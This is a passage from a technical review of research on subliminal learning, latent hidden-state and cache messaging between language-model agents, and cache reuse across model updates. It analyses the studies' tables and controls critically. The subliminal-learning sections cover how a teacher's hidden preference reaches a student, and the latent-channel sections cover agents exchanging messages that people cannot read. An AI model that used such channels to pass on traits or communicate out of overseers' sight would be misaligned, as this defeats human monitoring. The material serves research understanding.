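Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer through numbers between different base models. Stronger transfer between model families has mostly involved ordinary prose, and Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work which found that such prose still contained faint, readable traces of the preference. Models from different developers differ in so many ways that failed transfer between them doesn't show which difference matters.

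Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the differences separately. They used PolyPythia, a set of small language models that developers trained several times with different random seeds. The released models that should have differed only in their starting weights turned out not to, so Tang and colleagues retrained two of them. They also used OLMo models pretrained on different collections of text. They counted a student as a success if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

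| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median rise among successes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: random start only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: random start only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: pretraining text only | 48% | 3.4 |
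| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeded chance in every row, so it requires neither a shared random start nor a shared pretraining run. The effect between separately pretrained models is typically small, although one Pythia student that shared neither start nor data order with its teacher gained 61 points. Much of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text.

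"The same starting weights" can mean the same random weights from before pretraining or the same finished base model. Models that share only the random weights do much worse than models that share the base model, and in OLMo sharing the random weights gave no advantage. The theorem concerns the weights from which fine-tuning begins, which for language models are those of the base model. Sharing random starting weights was also not enough for averaging to work on most of Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers.

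Tang and colleagues also let students learn from the teacher's full probabilities on text the students wrote. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. But these probabilities include the probability of the animal's name. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names almost eliminated transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model. Much of the transfer across different models therefore seems to be ordinary distillation through a shared vocabulary.

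### Changing a model's weights and sending it a message

In all these experiments, the student receives the signal through training on thousands of examples, which change its weights. The teacher plays no part when the student later answers questions. The receiver of a latent message, by contrast, has fixed weights and must use the sender's state immediately. The hidden layers of Brockers and colleagues' students started out random, and only training made their states readable by the digit layer. The theorem compares how outputs respond to changes in weights, so it does not establish that one model's layers can process another's hidden states.

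Nief and colleagues ran one test without further training. They recorded the feed-forward outputs in the first half of the layers of a Qwen student that had acquired a preference. They then inserted these activations at the same layers of the original Qwen model, which was running under a different system prompt. The original model expressed the preference when they inserted the activations at many of the token positions they tried, but not when they inserted them at the last token before the answer.

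## Sending hidden states from one agent to another

Nief and colleagues inserted a descendant's activations into its parent to find out how subliminal learning works. Other researchers build systems of agents that complete tasks by exchanging hidden states or caches instead of written messages. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and role. These systems differ in how much training they need and in how closely related their agents are.

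### Inserting a single activation

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) describes a method that needs no training. The sender processes its prompt up to some layer, and the software copies the last token's hidden state. The receiver processes its own prompt up to a chosen layer, where the software replaces the hidden state of the receiver's last token with the sender's. The receiver then runs its remaining layers and writes an answer. One vector can represent a whole prompt because attention has already carried information from earlier tokens into the last one. Writing a message takes the sender one run per token, whereas this method takes a single partial run. Ramesh and Li report that the method uses less than a quarter of the total computation of a written exchange.

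They first tested the method with two copies of the same Llama model in games where only the sender has the necessary information. In one game, the sender reads that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and the receiver has to name the country she is in. In the other, the sender reads a note about three companies, and the receiver has to choose one to invest in. The percentages of correct answers were:

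| Model and game | No message | Text | Activation | One model reads both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, countries | 0 | 69 | 78 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, investments | 38.6 | 74.3 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, countries | 2 | 77 | 83 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, investments | 54.3 | 85.7 | 95.7 | 100 |

So a single vector can carry usable information between two copies of the same weights. The advantage over text may be somewhat inflated, because Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 in both models by trying many combinations on these same games.

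They then used Llama 3.2 3B as the sender and Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver on seven sets of 100 questions, with both models reading the same question. The text baseline was a debate, in which the models write answers, read each other's and revise their own. Sending activations did better than debate on five sets and equally well on one, but scored 64% to debate's 75% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The headline gain of 27% is a relative improvement on formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%. Over all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, activations averaged 62.7% and debate 60.7%, each with a reported uncertainty of about two points.

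Meta reportedly made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the result further. If so, this is communication between related models, but their coordinates still may not line up. The smaller model, which is the sender, has vectors of 3,072 numbers, while the receiver's have 4,096. The software therefore keeps the receiver's first 1,024 numbers and overwrites the rest with the sender's. The overwritten positions would correspond to the sender's only if the pruning had removed exactly those first 1,024.

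Ramesh and Li also tried three pairs from different developers, again with no fitted map. For biographies of computer scientists, the score is the share of known facts that the answer contains:

| Sender and receiver | Biographies: receiver alone | Debate | Activation | GSM8K: receiver alone | Debate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 60 | 75 | 64 |
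| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B | 85.5 | 63.2 | 89.6 | 35 | 65 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B | 94.6 | 70.3 | 88.1 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 75.4 | 79.5 | 58 | 75 | 75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B | 83.0 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B | 83.0 | 49.3 | 73.0 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

On biographies, the activation from another developer's model raised the receiver's score by at most one point and in one case lowered it by ten. On arithmetic, all three receivers improved by 10 to 17 points. However, every debate and activation score on arithmetic outside the Llama pair is a multiple of five, which suggests the test used about 20 questions instead of the stated 100. If so, a ten-point gain is a difference of two questions, which is weak evidence that unrelated models can read each other's hidden states directly.

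The receiver may also have improved for reasons unrelated to what the vector contained. Llama 3.2 3B alone scored 0% on professional law and 11% on college biology, although guessing among four options would give about 25%. Answers had to match exactly, so many probably failed on format, and an insertion that only changed how the receiver wrote its answer could have raised the score. A second copy of Llama 3.1 8B was also about as useful a sender as the 3B model, raising the receiver's score from 65% to 85% on high-school psychology and from 53% to 79% on public relations. Ramesh and Li did not try inserting a state from a different question, which would have shown whether the vector's content mattered.

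They report that activations help more when the two models' hidden states are more similar, which would suggest that related models should do better. However, they measure the gain against the average of the sender's and receiver's scores. By that measure, the Qwen sender improved results on biographies by ten points with the Llama receiver, but the receiver did only 0.1 points better than it did alone. Their similarity score, like many others, also can't detect that two models use different coordinates. A linear map fitted on web text improved four of the seven Llama results and worsened the other three.

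### One model in several roles

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* and produce text only for the final answer. In their system, LatentMAS, all agents run the same model with different instructions. One arrangement is a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver. In another, specialists in mathematics, science and code report to a summariser.

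Each agent reads the question and its instructions, then produces a series of "latent thoughts". The model normally turns its last hidden state h into a token and looks up that token's input vector. LatentMAS skips the token and feeds the hidden state back as the next input. Since the first layer expects vectors of a different kind, it first converts the state:

e = hW_a, with W_a ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

W_in holds each token's input vector, and W_out holds each token's output vector, which the model compares with h to score that token. The ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The software computes W_a once from the model's own weights. After a few dozen such steps (accuracy peaked at 40 to 80), the software copies the agent's key-value cache at every layer and places it in front of the next agent's cache, and only the last agent writes text.

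On nine benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, LatentMAS generated 70.8% fewer tokens than agents that wrote to each other when the agents worked in a chain, and 83.7% fewer when they worked as specialists. It was also about four times as fast. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The often quoted gain of 14.6% is over a single model. Zou and colleagues report average gains over text agents of 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the specialists, but the differences in their Qwen3 tables average only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. Results on two Llama models were similar.

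Their ablations with Qwen3-8B also suggest that passing the cache is not by itself better than passing text. The first row here comes from their main results for the chain:

| How agents reason | What they pass on | GSM8K | MBPP+ (programming) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Text | Cache | 90.1 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Latent thoughts | Text, last 128 tokens only | 85.5 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
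| Latent thoughts | Cache | 93.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

When agents reasoned in text, replacing their written messages with caches lowered accuracy on all three tests. Caches did better than text when agents reasoned in latent thoughts, but the comparison was uneven because the text messages were cut to 128 tokens. The savings are better established than any gain in accuracy. Liu similarly concludes that latent messages are most useful between compatible models, where agents don't have to write and re-read text.

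Zou and colleagues prove that the transfer is lossless, meaning that the next agent computes the same result from the cache as it would by reprocessing the previous agent's inputs and latent thoughts. The proof requires the same model to produce and read the cache. LatentMAS is in effect one model that reads several sets of instructions in a row and keeps its memory between them, so it provides no evidence about whether a descendant could read its parent's cache. Zou and colleagues state their assumption more loosely, as a requirement that the agents' layers have the same shape, but the proof would fail for separately pretrained models of matching shape. For agents that run different models, they suggest training an adapter and point to the work on Git Re-Basin and model soups.

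They also argue that latent thoughts can hold far more than text. Suppose each of a hidden state's d dimensions can express a concept positively, negatively or not at all. Then m latent thoughts can take 3^(dm) different values, while n tokens from a vocabulary of V can take only Vⁿ. To match the latent thoughts, the text needs

n ≥ dm · log 3 / log V

tokens. For Qwen3-4B, that is about 236 tokens for each latent thought. This is only a capacity, and it rests on an assumption about how models store concepts.

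### Training the receiver to read hidden states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system that trains the receiver instead of relying on its compatibility with the sender. The sender writes a plan for a task, and the software records the sender's last-layer hidden state for each token. A small trained adapter processes these states, and the receiver takes them as input in place of the plan's words.

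Du and colleagues train the receiver to produce the right actions and add two terms to the loss. The first rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to a message from another task. The second keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan, since it could otherwise satisfy the first term with odd but useless outputs. During training, they also replace a varying share of the hidden states with the ordinary input vectors of the plan's words, which makes the new format easier to learn.

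The receivers were base models and the senders were their instruction-tuned versions, so each main pair came from one lineage. The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The table gives the percentages of tasks completed, with familiar kinds of task before the slash and unfamiliar ones after it:

| Receiver | No message | Written plan instead | Fine-tuned on written plans | Latent message | Latent message from another task |
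|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 62.2 | 64.3 / 62.4 | 67.1 / 64.9 | 70.5 / 65.4 | 61.4 / 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.5 / 44.0 | 54.5 / 47.3 | 57.9 / 50.8 | 61.2 / 57.5 | 53.6 / 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.6 / 58.4 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 69.4 / 70.8 | 70.7 / 70.9 | 65.0 / 63.4 |

Latent messages did best throughout, but for the two larger models their lead over fine-tuning on written plans was between 0.1 and 3.3 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, latent messages scored slightly lower than that baseline overall (36.9% against 38.4%) but slightly higher on the hardest problems (15.8% against 15.1%).

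The time savings depend on compressing the message. A full-length message takes 9.19 seconds to produce and an eight-vector message takes 0.39 seconds, hence the claimed 24-fold speed-up. Training the sender to write short messages cut the eight-vector time to 0.20 seconds. With these short messages, the Qwen2.5 7B receiver completed 66.4% of familiar tasks but only 60.5% of unfamiliar ones, slightly fewer than with no message.

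Without the adapter, success fell to about 4%. The ablation doesn't show how much of that drop comes from differences between the base model and the instruction-tuned version whose hidden states it reads, because the adapter also has to bridge the gap between a model's last layer and its input. LatentMAS has to convert its states for the same reason, even though its agents share all their weights.

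Du and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.1 8B receiver on messages from Qwen2.5 7B. It completed 71.0% of familiar tasks and 71.4% of unfamiliar ones, slightly more than with messages from its own model family. Shared ancestry apparently gives a trained receiver no advantage on this test. However, a Llama model fine-tuned on written plans does nearly as well, so the evidence would be stronger if Du and colleagues had also given this receiver Qwen messages from the wrong task.

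Such training may have to be repeated for each new use. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies trained channels between models that produce text by refining many positions at once instead of adding one token at a time. In its first attempts to reuse a channel on a different kind of task without retraining, the channel gave no detectable benefit.

### Replacing the message with the wrong one

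A receiver that does better with a latent message may be using what the message contains. It may also benefit from the additional computation or context, whatever the content. To separate these effects, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran LatentMAS with four kinds of message:

- no message
- the sender's message for the current question
- a message of similar length that the sender produced for a different question in the same test
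- a message that the receiver produced for itself with the same amount of computation

The total effect on accuracy then divides exactly into two parts:

(current − none) = (other question − none) + (current − other question)

The first part on the right is what remains when the message concerns the wrong question, and the second is the value of the right content. The results, in percentage points, were:

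| Model and test | Total effect | Effect of a message about another question | Added value of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-C (science) | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-C (science) | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

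On MATH-500, the 8B model gained ten points from its messages, but it also gained eight from messages about a different problem. The 4B model's near-zero result on GSM8K combines two opposite effects. Messages about another question lowered its accuracy, and the right content recovered most of the loss, so this receiver did use the content. The samples are small (40 to 100 questions), and several of the differences, including the 1.88 points on MATH-500, are compatible with zero.

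The receiver's own messages were sometimes as good as the sender's. For the 4B model on GSM8K, the sender's message was two points worse than the receiver's own, a difference compatible with zero. For the 8B model on MATH-500, it was ten points better, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 20. All the agents have the same weights, so this kind of difference comes from the instructions and the course of the computation, not from another model's knowledge. Zhang and Emu did not include written messages, so their audit doesn't show whether text would have done better.

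Interlat's receivers depend more clearly on the content of the messages. The Qwen2.5 7B receiver did slightly worse with a message from another task than with no message, so its whole gain came from having the right message. However, Du and colleagues had trained it to distinguish the right message from a wrong one. The 0.5B receiver's results are harder to explain. When they applied a random rotation to its messages, which should have made them unreadable, it still completed 59.1% of familiar tasks, compared with 61.2% normally and 50.5% with no message.

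How much a latent message helps also depends on the information the receiver already has. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) ran the same tests in two situations. When only the sender had the information needed to answer, passing on the right cache raised performance to or near its maximum in five models from three families. When the receiver could solve the problem alone, the right cache helped less than claimed for the system under test, and in a second model family it had no detectable advantage over the wrong one. This agrees with the strong results in Ramesh and Li's games, where only the sender had the necessary information. In their tests with models from different developers, both models received the same question and no receiver got a mismatched activation, so those results can't establish that unrelated models can read each other's hidden states.

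## Reusing a key-value cache after fine-tuning or a model update

In LatentMAS, the same weights produced and used every cache, so the transfer lost no information. Developers also have a reason to pass caches between models with different weights, because this can avoid processing the same text twice. Suppose a coding agent and a testing agent are different fine-tunes of one base model, and both need the same long conversation. Each normally runs the whole conversation through all its layers before producing its first word, and the time this takes grows faster than the length of the text. If the testing agent loads the coding agent's cache instead, it only has to process new text, such as its own instructions. An updated chatbot could likewise continue an old conversation by loading the previous version's cache.

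*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a ready cache cuts the prefill time for a 40,000-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 4 seconds to 0.08 seconds. The receiving model could have read the text itself, so its results with its own cache provide an exact standard for judging its results with the borrowed one. Most of the agent experiments had no such standard.

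### Recomputing the sensitive layers

Liu and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, each pair with a common base. The models range in size from Phi-3.5-mini to Llama-3.1-70B. In some pairs the receiver is a fine-tune of the sender, and in others both are fine-tunes of the same base, such as a chat model that receives the cache of a model tuned on finance. They tested each pair on three of six datasets, which cover questions about long documents, summarisation and code completion. They used only datasets on which the receiver does better than the sender, so the weaker model had always processed the text.

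In the first experiment, the receiver used the sender's entire cache. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, most receivers lost more than half their F1 score, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer. They still did better than the senders did alone. Losses on the other datasets varied between sender-receiver pairs.

To find out where the damage arises, Liu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with the sender's one layer at a time and let the receiver compute the rest. They called a layer critical if using the sender's cache for it lowered the F1 score by more than 10%. On average, 11% of layers were critical. The critical layers varied between pairs of models but stayed largely the same across inputs for a given pair.

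The receiver can recompute the critical layers and borrow the rest of the cache, but it lacks the inputs it needs to start recomputing. In one example, the critical layers are 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. To compute its own keys and values at layer 16, the receiver needs the hidden states that enter that layer for every token of the text. Running the skipped earlier layers to get them would cancel much of the saving, so DroidSpeak also borrows the sender's hidden states at layer 16. These take up two to four times as much memory as a layer's cache entries. They also differ from the receiver's own states, which introduces an error into everything the receiver computes from them.

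Recomputing only the critical layers would require borrowed hidden states at layers 16, 20 and 25, introducing a new error each time. Recomputing the whole block from layer 16 to 27 requires them only at layer 16. This produced a much smaller output error, although the receiver recomputes twelve layers instead of seven.

DroidSpeak chooses which layers to recompute by testing different contiguous blocks of layers on 50 HotpotQA examples. It picks the smallest block that keeps the score within 5% of the receiver's own. A model with 32 layers has 528 such blocks, and testing them takes about three hours on one graphics processor. Treating the layers in pairs cuts the time to about a third. For one pair of models, Liu and colleagues tested blocks chosen on one dataset on a different dataset. The scores differed from those of blocks chosen on the test data itself by 2 points on average and 4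 at most.

With these blocks recomputed, prefill was 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast (2.1 on average) as when the receiver read the text itself, with little loss of quality. In a programming workflow with two agents, the first token arrived 2.7 times sooner at the same success rate. Liu and colleagues published the final version at NSDI, a networked systems conference, in 2026. Other repairs also seem to work with a related model's cache. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) reports that the F1 scores of most repairs change by less than 0.02 on average when another version of the model wrote the cache.

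DroidSpeak also provides evidence about hidden states. The receiver's first recomputed layer takes in a related model's hidden state for every token of a long text, with no fitted map, and the answers stay nearly as good. This is a more demanding test than adding one steering vector to a parent model and its descendant. However, it doesn't show that the common base makes the transfer work, because Liu and colleagues didn't test any two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining runs.

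### Four model updates

*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) studies updates in which a developer trains an existing model further without changing its architecture or size. The updated model reuses its predecessor's whole cache without recomputing any of it.

Tao and colleagues' main test is a lookup task. The text consists of filler sentences and records such as "yet:vector", whose key and value are each a single token. A record appears about every 16 tokens, so a 32,000-token text contains about 2,000. The model has to return the value for a given key. At each length, they asked 192 questions about eight texts.

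They also count how many answers the borrowed cache spoils. The harmful flip rate is

100 × (answers that are right with the model's own cache but wrong with the old one) / (answers that are right with its own cache)

At 32,000 tokens, the results in percent were:

| Update | Parameters, billions | Updated model, own cache | Updated model, old cache | Old model, own cache | Harmful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
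| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 750 | 86.46 | 90.62 | 89.58 | 4.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 552 | 97.92 | 97.92 | 98.44 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 284 | 25.52 | 31.25 | 55.73 | 26.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 30.5 | 55.21 | 13.02 | 0.00 | 78.30 |

The V4-Flash row shows why the flip rate is useful. The updated model answered 49 of the 192 questions correctly with its own cache and 60 with the old one. Switching to the old cache made it get 24 more questions right but 13 of the original 49 wrong, a loss of about a quarter that the overall score doesn't show. In the Qwen update, the same switch made the model get 83 of its original 106 wrong and only two more right.

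The old Qwen model scored zero because it writes out its reasoning before answering, which used up the eight tokens allowed for an answer. Its cache was still usable, at least for short texts. At 512 tokens, the updated model scored 80.21% with the old model's cache and 87.50% with its own. The gap was much wider at 32,000 tokens, even though Tao and colleagues had corrected for differences in how the two versions encode position.

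For V4.1-Flash, the test extended to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, the model's scores with the old cache and with its own were within about one point of each other. At longer lengths, it scored 5 to 8 points lower with the old cache. At 512,000 tokens, it scored 61.46% with the old cache and 66.15% with its own.

The two old caches that raised the score came from GLM-5.2 and the first V4-Flash. At 32,000 tokens, both models were better at this task than their successors, so a successor could benefit from text that the better model had processed. The evidence from GLM is weak, because the gain was only eight questions and GLM-5.2 was slightly worse than GLM-5.3 on all the shorter texts. The first V4-Flash was better than its successor at every length tested, and its cache helped at all of them.

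### Useful caches and faithful caches

A receiver can give good answers with a borrowed cache even when they differ from the answers it would have given with its own. Tao and colleagues therefore treat usefulness and faithfulness as separate criteria. A borrowed cache is useful if the receiver does the task well with it, and faithful if the receiver behaves as it would with its own cache.

The clearest example is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the base model for the V4-Flash models. On the lookup task, it typically restates the question instead of answering, and it scores 0% at every length. When Tao and colleagues gave it the tuned V4-Flash's cache for the same text, it scored 91.15% at 2,000 tokens and 35.42% at 32,000. The base model's weights had not changed and it processed the question itself, so its score would have stayed at 0% if the tuned model's cache had matched its own.

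The cached text contained both the records and an instruction to return only the value. Part of the effect probably comes from the tuned model having processed that instruction, but the experiment can't separate this from its processing of the records. The eight-token limit was not the base model's only obstacle. When Tao and colleagues let it continue past its own first eight tokens, the right value was the most likely next token for only one of 192 questions at 512 tokens. A base model can evidently use the cache of a model fine-tuned from it. Minder and colleagues tested the reverse direction by running a chat model on its base model's hidden states.

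To measure faithfulness, Tao and colleagues compare the receiver's probabilities for the next token with its own cache, p, and with the borrowed one, q. They call the result Functional Cache Divergence (FCD). If m is the average of p and q, then

FCD = (50 / ln 2) × [KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. FCD is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 100 when they have no token in common. Suppose the receiver gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with its own cache, and 0.6 and 0.4 with the borrowed one. FCD is then about 9, although the receiver picks the same token both times.

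For the V4-Flash update, the average FCD on the lookup task rose from 2.87 at 512 tokens to 30.62 at 32,000. When the models continued ordinary educational web pages, it stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 at all lengths. Tao and colleagues suggest the difference arises because ordinary text has other clues, such as grammar and the preceding words, whereas the value for an arbitrary key can only come from the cached records. Longer texts also contain more records that compete with the right one.

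A high FCD doesn't mean that the old cache did harm. At 32,000 tokens, FCD averaged 66.15 for answers that the old cache changed from right to wrong and 63.23 for answers that it changed from wrong to right. It averaged 9.99 for answers that were right with or without the old cache.

They also asked ordinary questions about documents, again with the V4-Flash update. The scores are F1, except for BABILong, where they are the percentage of correct answers:

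| Dataset | Typical text length, tokens | Own cache | Old cache | Identical answers | Speed-up to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | 1,700 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 66% | 0.86× |
| HotpotQA | 14,300 | 69.3 | 66.3 | 70% | 5.08× |
| 2WikiMQA | 6,400 | 61.7 | 54.7 | 60% | 2.10× |
| MultiFieldQA | 7,700 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 41% | 2.51× |

The speed-ups depend on the old cache already being in storage. For the short BABILong texts, loading the cache took longer than processing the text again. On MultiFieldQA, most answers changed even though the average score stayed nearly the same.

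Some answers changed only in where they stopped. Asked which of two bands was still together, the updated model answered "Switchfoot" with its own cache and "Switchfoot is still together" with the old one. Only one of the four words in the second answer matches the one-word reference, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.40 instead of 1. The old cache changed the substance of other answers, in one case making the model confuse the place where a man's father died with a place associated with the man himself.

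Some of these changes come from saving and reloading the cache, even when the model stays the same. When Tao and colleagues saved the updated model's own cache and loaded it again through the same software, only 61% of the answers on MultiFieldQA matched those of an ordinary run. Reloading also lowered the score by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 1.3 on 2WikiMQA, which leaves losses of about 2.0 and 5.8 points from the change of model.

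The differences build up from layer to layer. At layer 37 of 43, Tao and colleagues replaced only that layer's cache in the updated model with the old one, and the attention output hardly changed (a relative squared difference of 0.019). When they replaced the hidden state entering the layer with one that earlier layers had computed from old caches, the difference was 0.473. A late layer's output can therefore be wrong even if its own cache is nearly right. Restoring the updated model's own caches in the last seven layers recovered only one of four answers that the old cache had spoiled. This supports DroidSpeak's approach of choosing layers by their effect on the final score instead of by how much their caches differ.

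### Correcting the cache with a linear map

Instead of recomputing layers, one can try to translate the old cache. Tao and colleagues adapted a translator designed for models of different sizes in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026). The translator predicts a key in the receiver from the sender's keys for the same token in several layers, which it multiplies by fitted weights before adding a constant. Each attention head has its own weights, and values have a separate map.

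Let X contain the sender's entries for a sample of tokens and Y the receiver's, each with its mean subtracted. The weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small added term λ. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so columns of X can nearly duplicate each other, and the added term keeps the calculation stable when they do. Heo and colleagues undo the rotation that encodes a key's position before mapping the key, then apply the receiver's rotation, so the same weights work anywhere in a text. They fitted the map on 500 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, which took up to an hour and a half on eight graphics processors.

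Heo and colleagues tested six pairs of models. Qwen3-32B with a translated cache from Qwen3-14B kept 97.6% of its accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B with a cache from the 8B model kept 72.8%, but only 18.2% on school arithmetic. Ministral 3 14B with a cache from the 8B model kept 41.6%, which is close to what guessing would score on the multiple-choice tests. Maps that predicted the receiver's cache more accurately did not reliably give better results. Over twelve comparisons, this accuracy had a correlation of −0.20 with performance on a sentence-completion test. The similarity of the resulting attention outputs predicted performance better, with a correlation of 0.57.

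For model updates, the map's results were mixed. The table gives percentages of correct answers on the lookup task:

| Update and text length | Own cache | Old cache, unchanged | Old cache, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, 2,000 tokens | 92.19 | 96.35 | 92.19 |
| V4-Flash, 16,000 tokens | 50.52 | 65.10 | 59.38 |
| V4-Flash, 32,000 tokens | 25.52 | 31.25 | 40.10 |
| V4.1-Flash, 256,000 tokens | 80.73 | 72.40 | 52.60 |
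| V4.1-Flash, 512,000 tokens | 66.15 | 61.46 | 40.10 |

The map is meant to reproduce the receiver's own cache. In the V4-Flash update, the old cache was better than the receiver's own, so matching the receiver's cache more closely could lower the score. This may have happened at 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, but it doesn't explain the result at 32,000 tokens, where the mapped cache did better than both of the other caches.

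The V4.1-Flash results point to a problem with the fit. Leaving a cache unchanged is itself a linear map, so a regression with the corresponding layer among its inputs could in principle have found it. Instead, the regression produced a map that did 20 points worse than the unchanged cache. It was fitted on ordinary web texts of 1,024 tokens, which contain nothing like a list of arbitrary records hundreds of times as long. When two models are closely related, a map fitted on the wrong kind of text can evidently do worse than reusing the cache unchanged.

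### Why full reuse failed in one study and often worked in the other

Both studies used HotpotQA. Most of DroidSpeak's receivers lost more than half their score when they used a related model's whole cache, while the updated V4-Flash lost 3 points out of 69. The choice of task affects the results within each study, but it can't explain this difference between them.

Tao and colleagues suggest that larger models with better retrieval are more robust. In their study, the two largest models lost the fewest answers and the smallest lost the most. But the study covers only four updates from three developers, and these differ in much more than size. Retrieval ability also doesn't explain the order. At 32,000 tokens, the updated V4-Flash retrieved less than the updated Qwen when each used its own cache, yet it lost a much smaller share of its correct answers from reusing the old cache. In DroidSpeak,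 size offered no clear protection at up to 70 billion parameters. The December 2024 version by Liu and colleagues reports large HotpotQA losses across its model pairs, which included Llama-3.1-70B and its instruction-tuned version.

Smaller models don't always fail badly either. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current value of facts that had changed during a text. Qwen3-8B answered 84.2% of 240 questions correctly with its own cache and 76.2% with the cache of its base version. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 72.5% with its own cache to 82.9% with the cache of Qwen3.6-27B. The gain disappeared when the researchers hid the outdated records, so the borrowed cache may have helped mainly by keeping the model from repeating old values.

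The amount of further training is another plausible cause. Tao and colleagues' updates continue the training of a finished model, usually for similar purposes, whereas some of DroidSpeak's pairs were fine-tuned from the base in different ways. The Qwen update, which had the worst losses, also changed the model from one that reasons before it answers to one that answers directly. But neither study reports how much the weights changed. The step from V4-Flash-Base to V4-Flash covers all of the model's tuning and is probably larger than the later update, yet it produced the largest improvement.

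In that case, however, the model that wrote the cache was better at the task, whereas DroidSpeak's sender is always the weaker model by design. With a borrowed cache, DroidSpeak's receivers scored between the sender's result and their own, as the updated V4-Flash did on the lookup task. Part of DroidSpeak's loss may therefore come from the weaker model's processing of the text rather than from the receiver's inability to use the cache. On HotpotQA, the two V4-Flash versions were about equally good (69.4 and 69.3), so a weaker sender could explain little of any loss there. On 2WikiMQA, the old version scored 58.9 and the new one 61.7, but the new one scored only 54.7 with the old cache. A weaker sender can't explain a score below both models' own, so some of that loss must come from the mismatch between the models or from the transfer itself.

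## How closely related the sender and receiver must be

In most cache-reuse experiments, the paired models differed in size, task and developer as well as in how closely they were related. Two studies from autumn 2026 keep the architecture and tokenizer fixed and change only the weights that produce the cache. Deng and colleagues give one receiver the caches of three models that are related to it to different degrees. Shi and colleagues test six pairs of closely related models and one pair that they attribute to separate pretraining runs.

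### One missing fact

Deng and colleagues test whether a receiver can recover a fact that only the sender has read. They use questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, whose answers appear word for word in the passage and are at most four words long. The sender reads the full passage. The receiver reads a copy with the answer blanked out, gets some part of the sender's internal state, and must answer the question.

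The main receiver is Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in most experiments the sender is a second copy of it. The receiver answers 18% of 200 questions correctly without help (the floor) and 66.5% when it reads the full passage itself (the ceiling). The hidden-state experiments use 120 questions, with a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 74.2%.

Four controls check that an improvement comes from the sender's reading of the passage:

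- inserting the receiver's own state from the blanked passage at the same place
- inserting the sender's state at a place that has nothing to do with the missing fact
- inserting the sender's state for a different question
- for trained components, testing only on answers that never occurred in training

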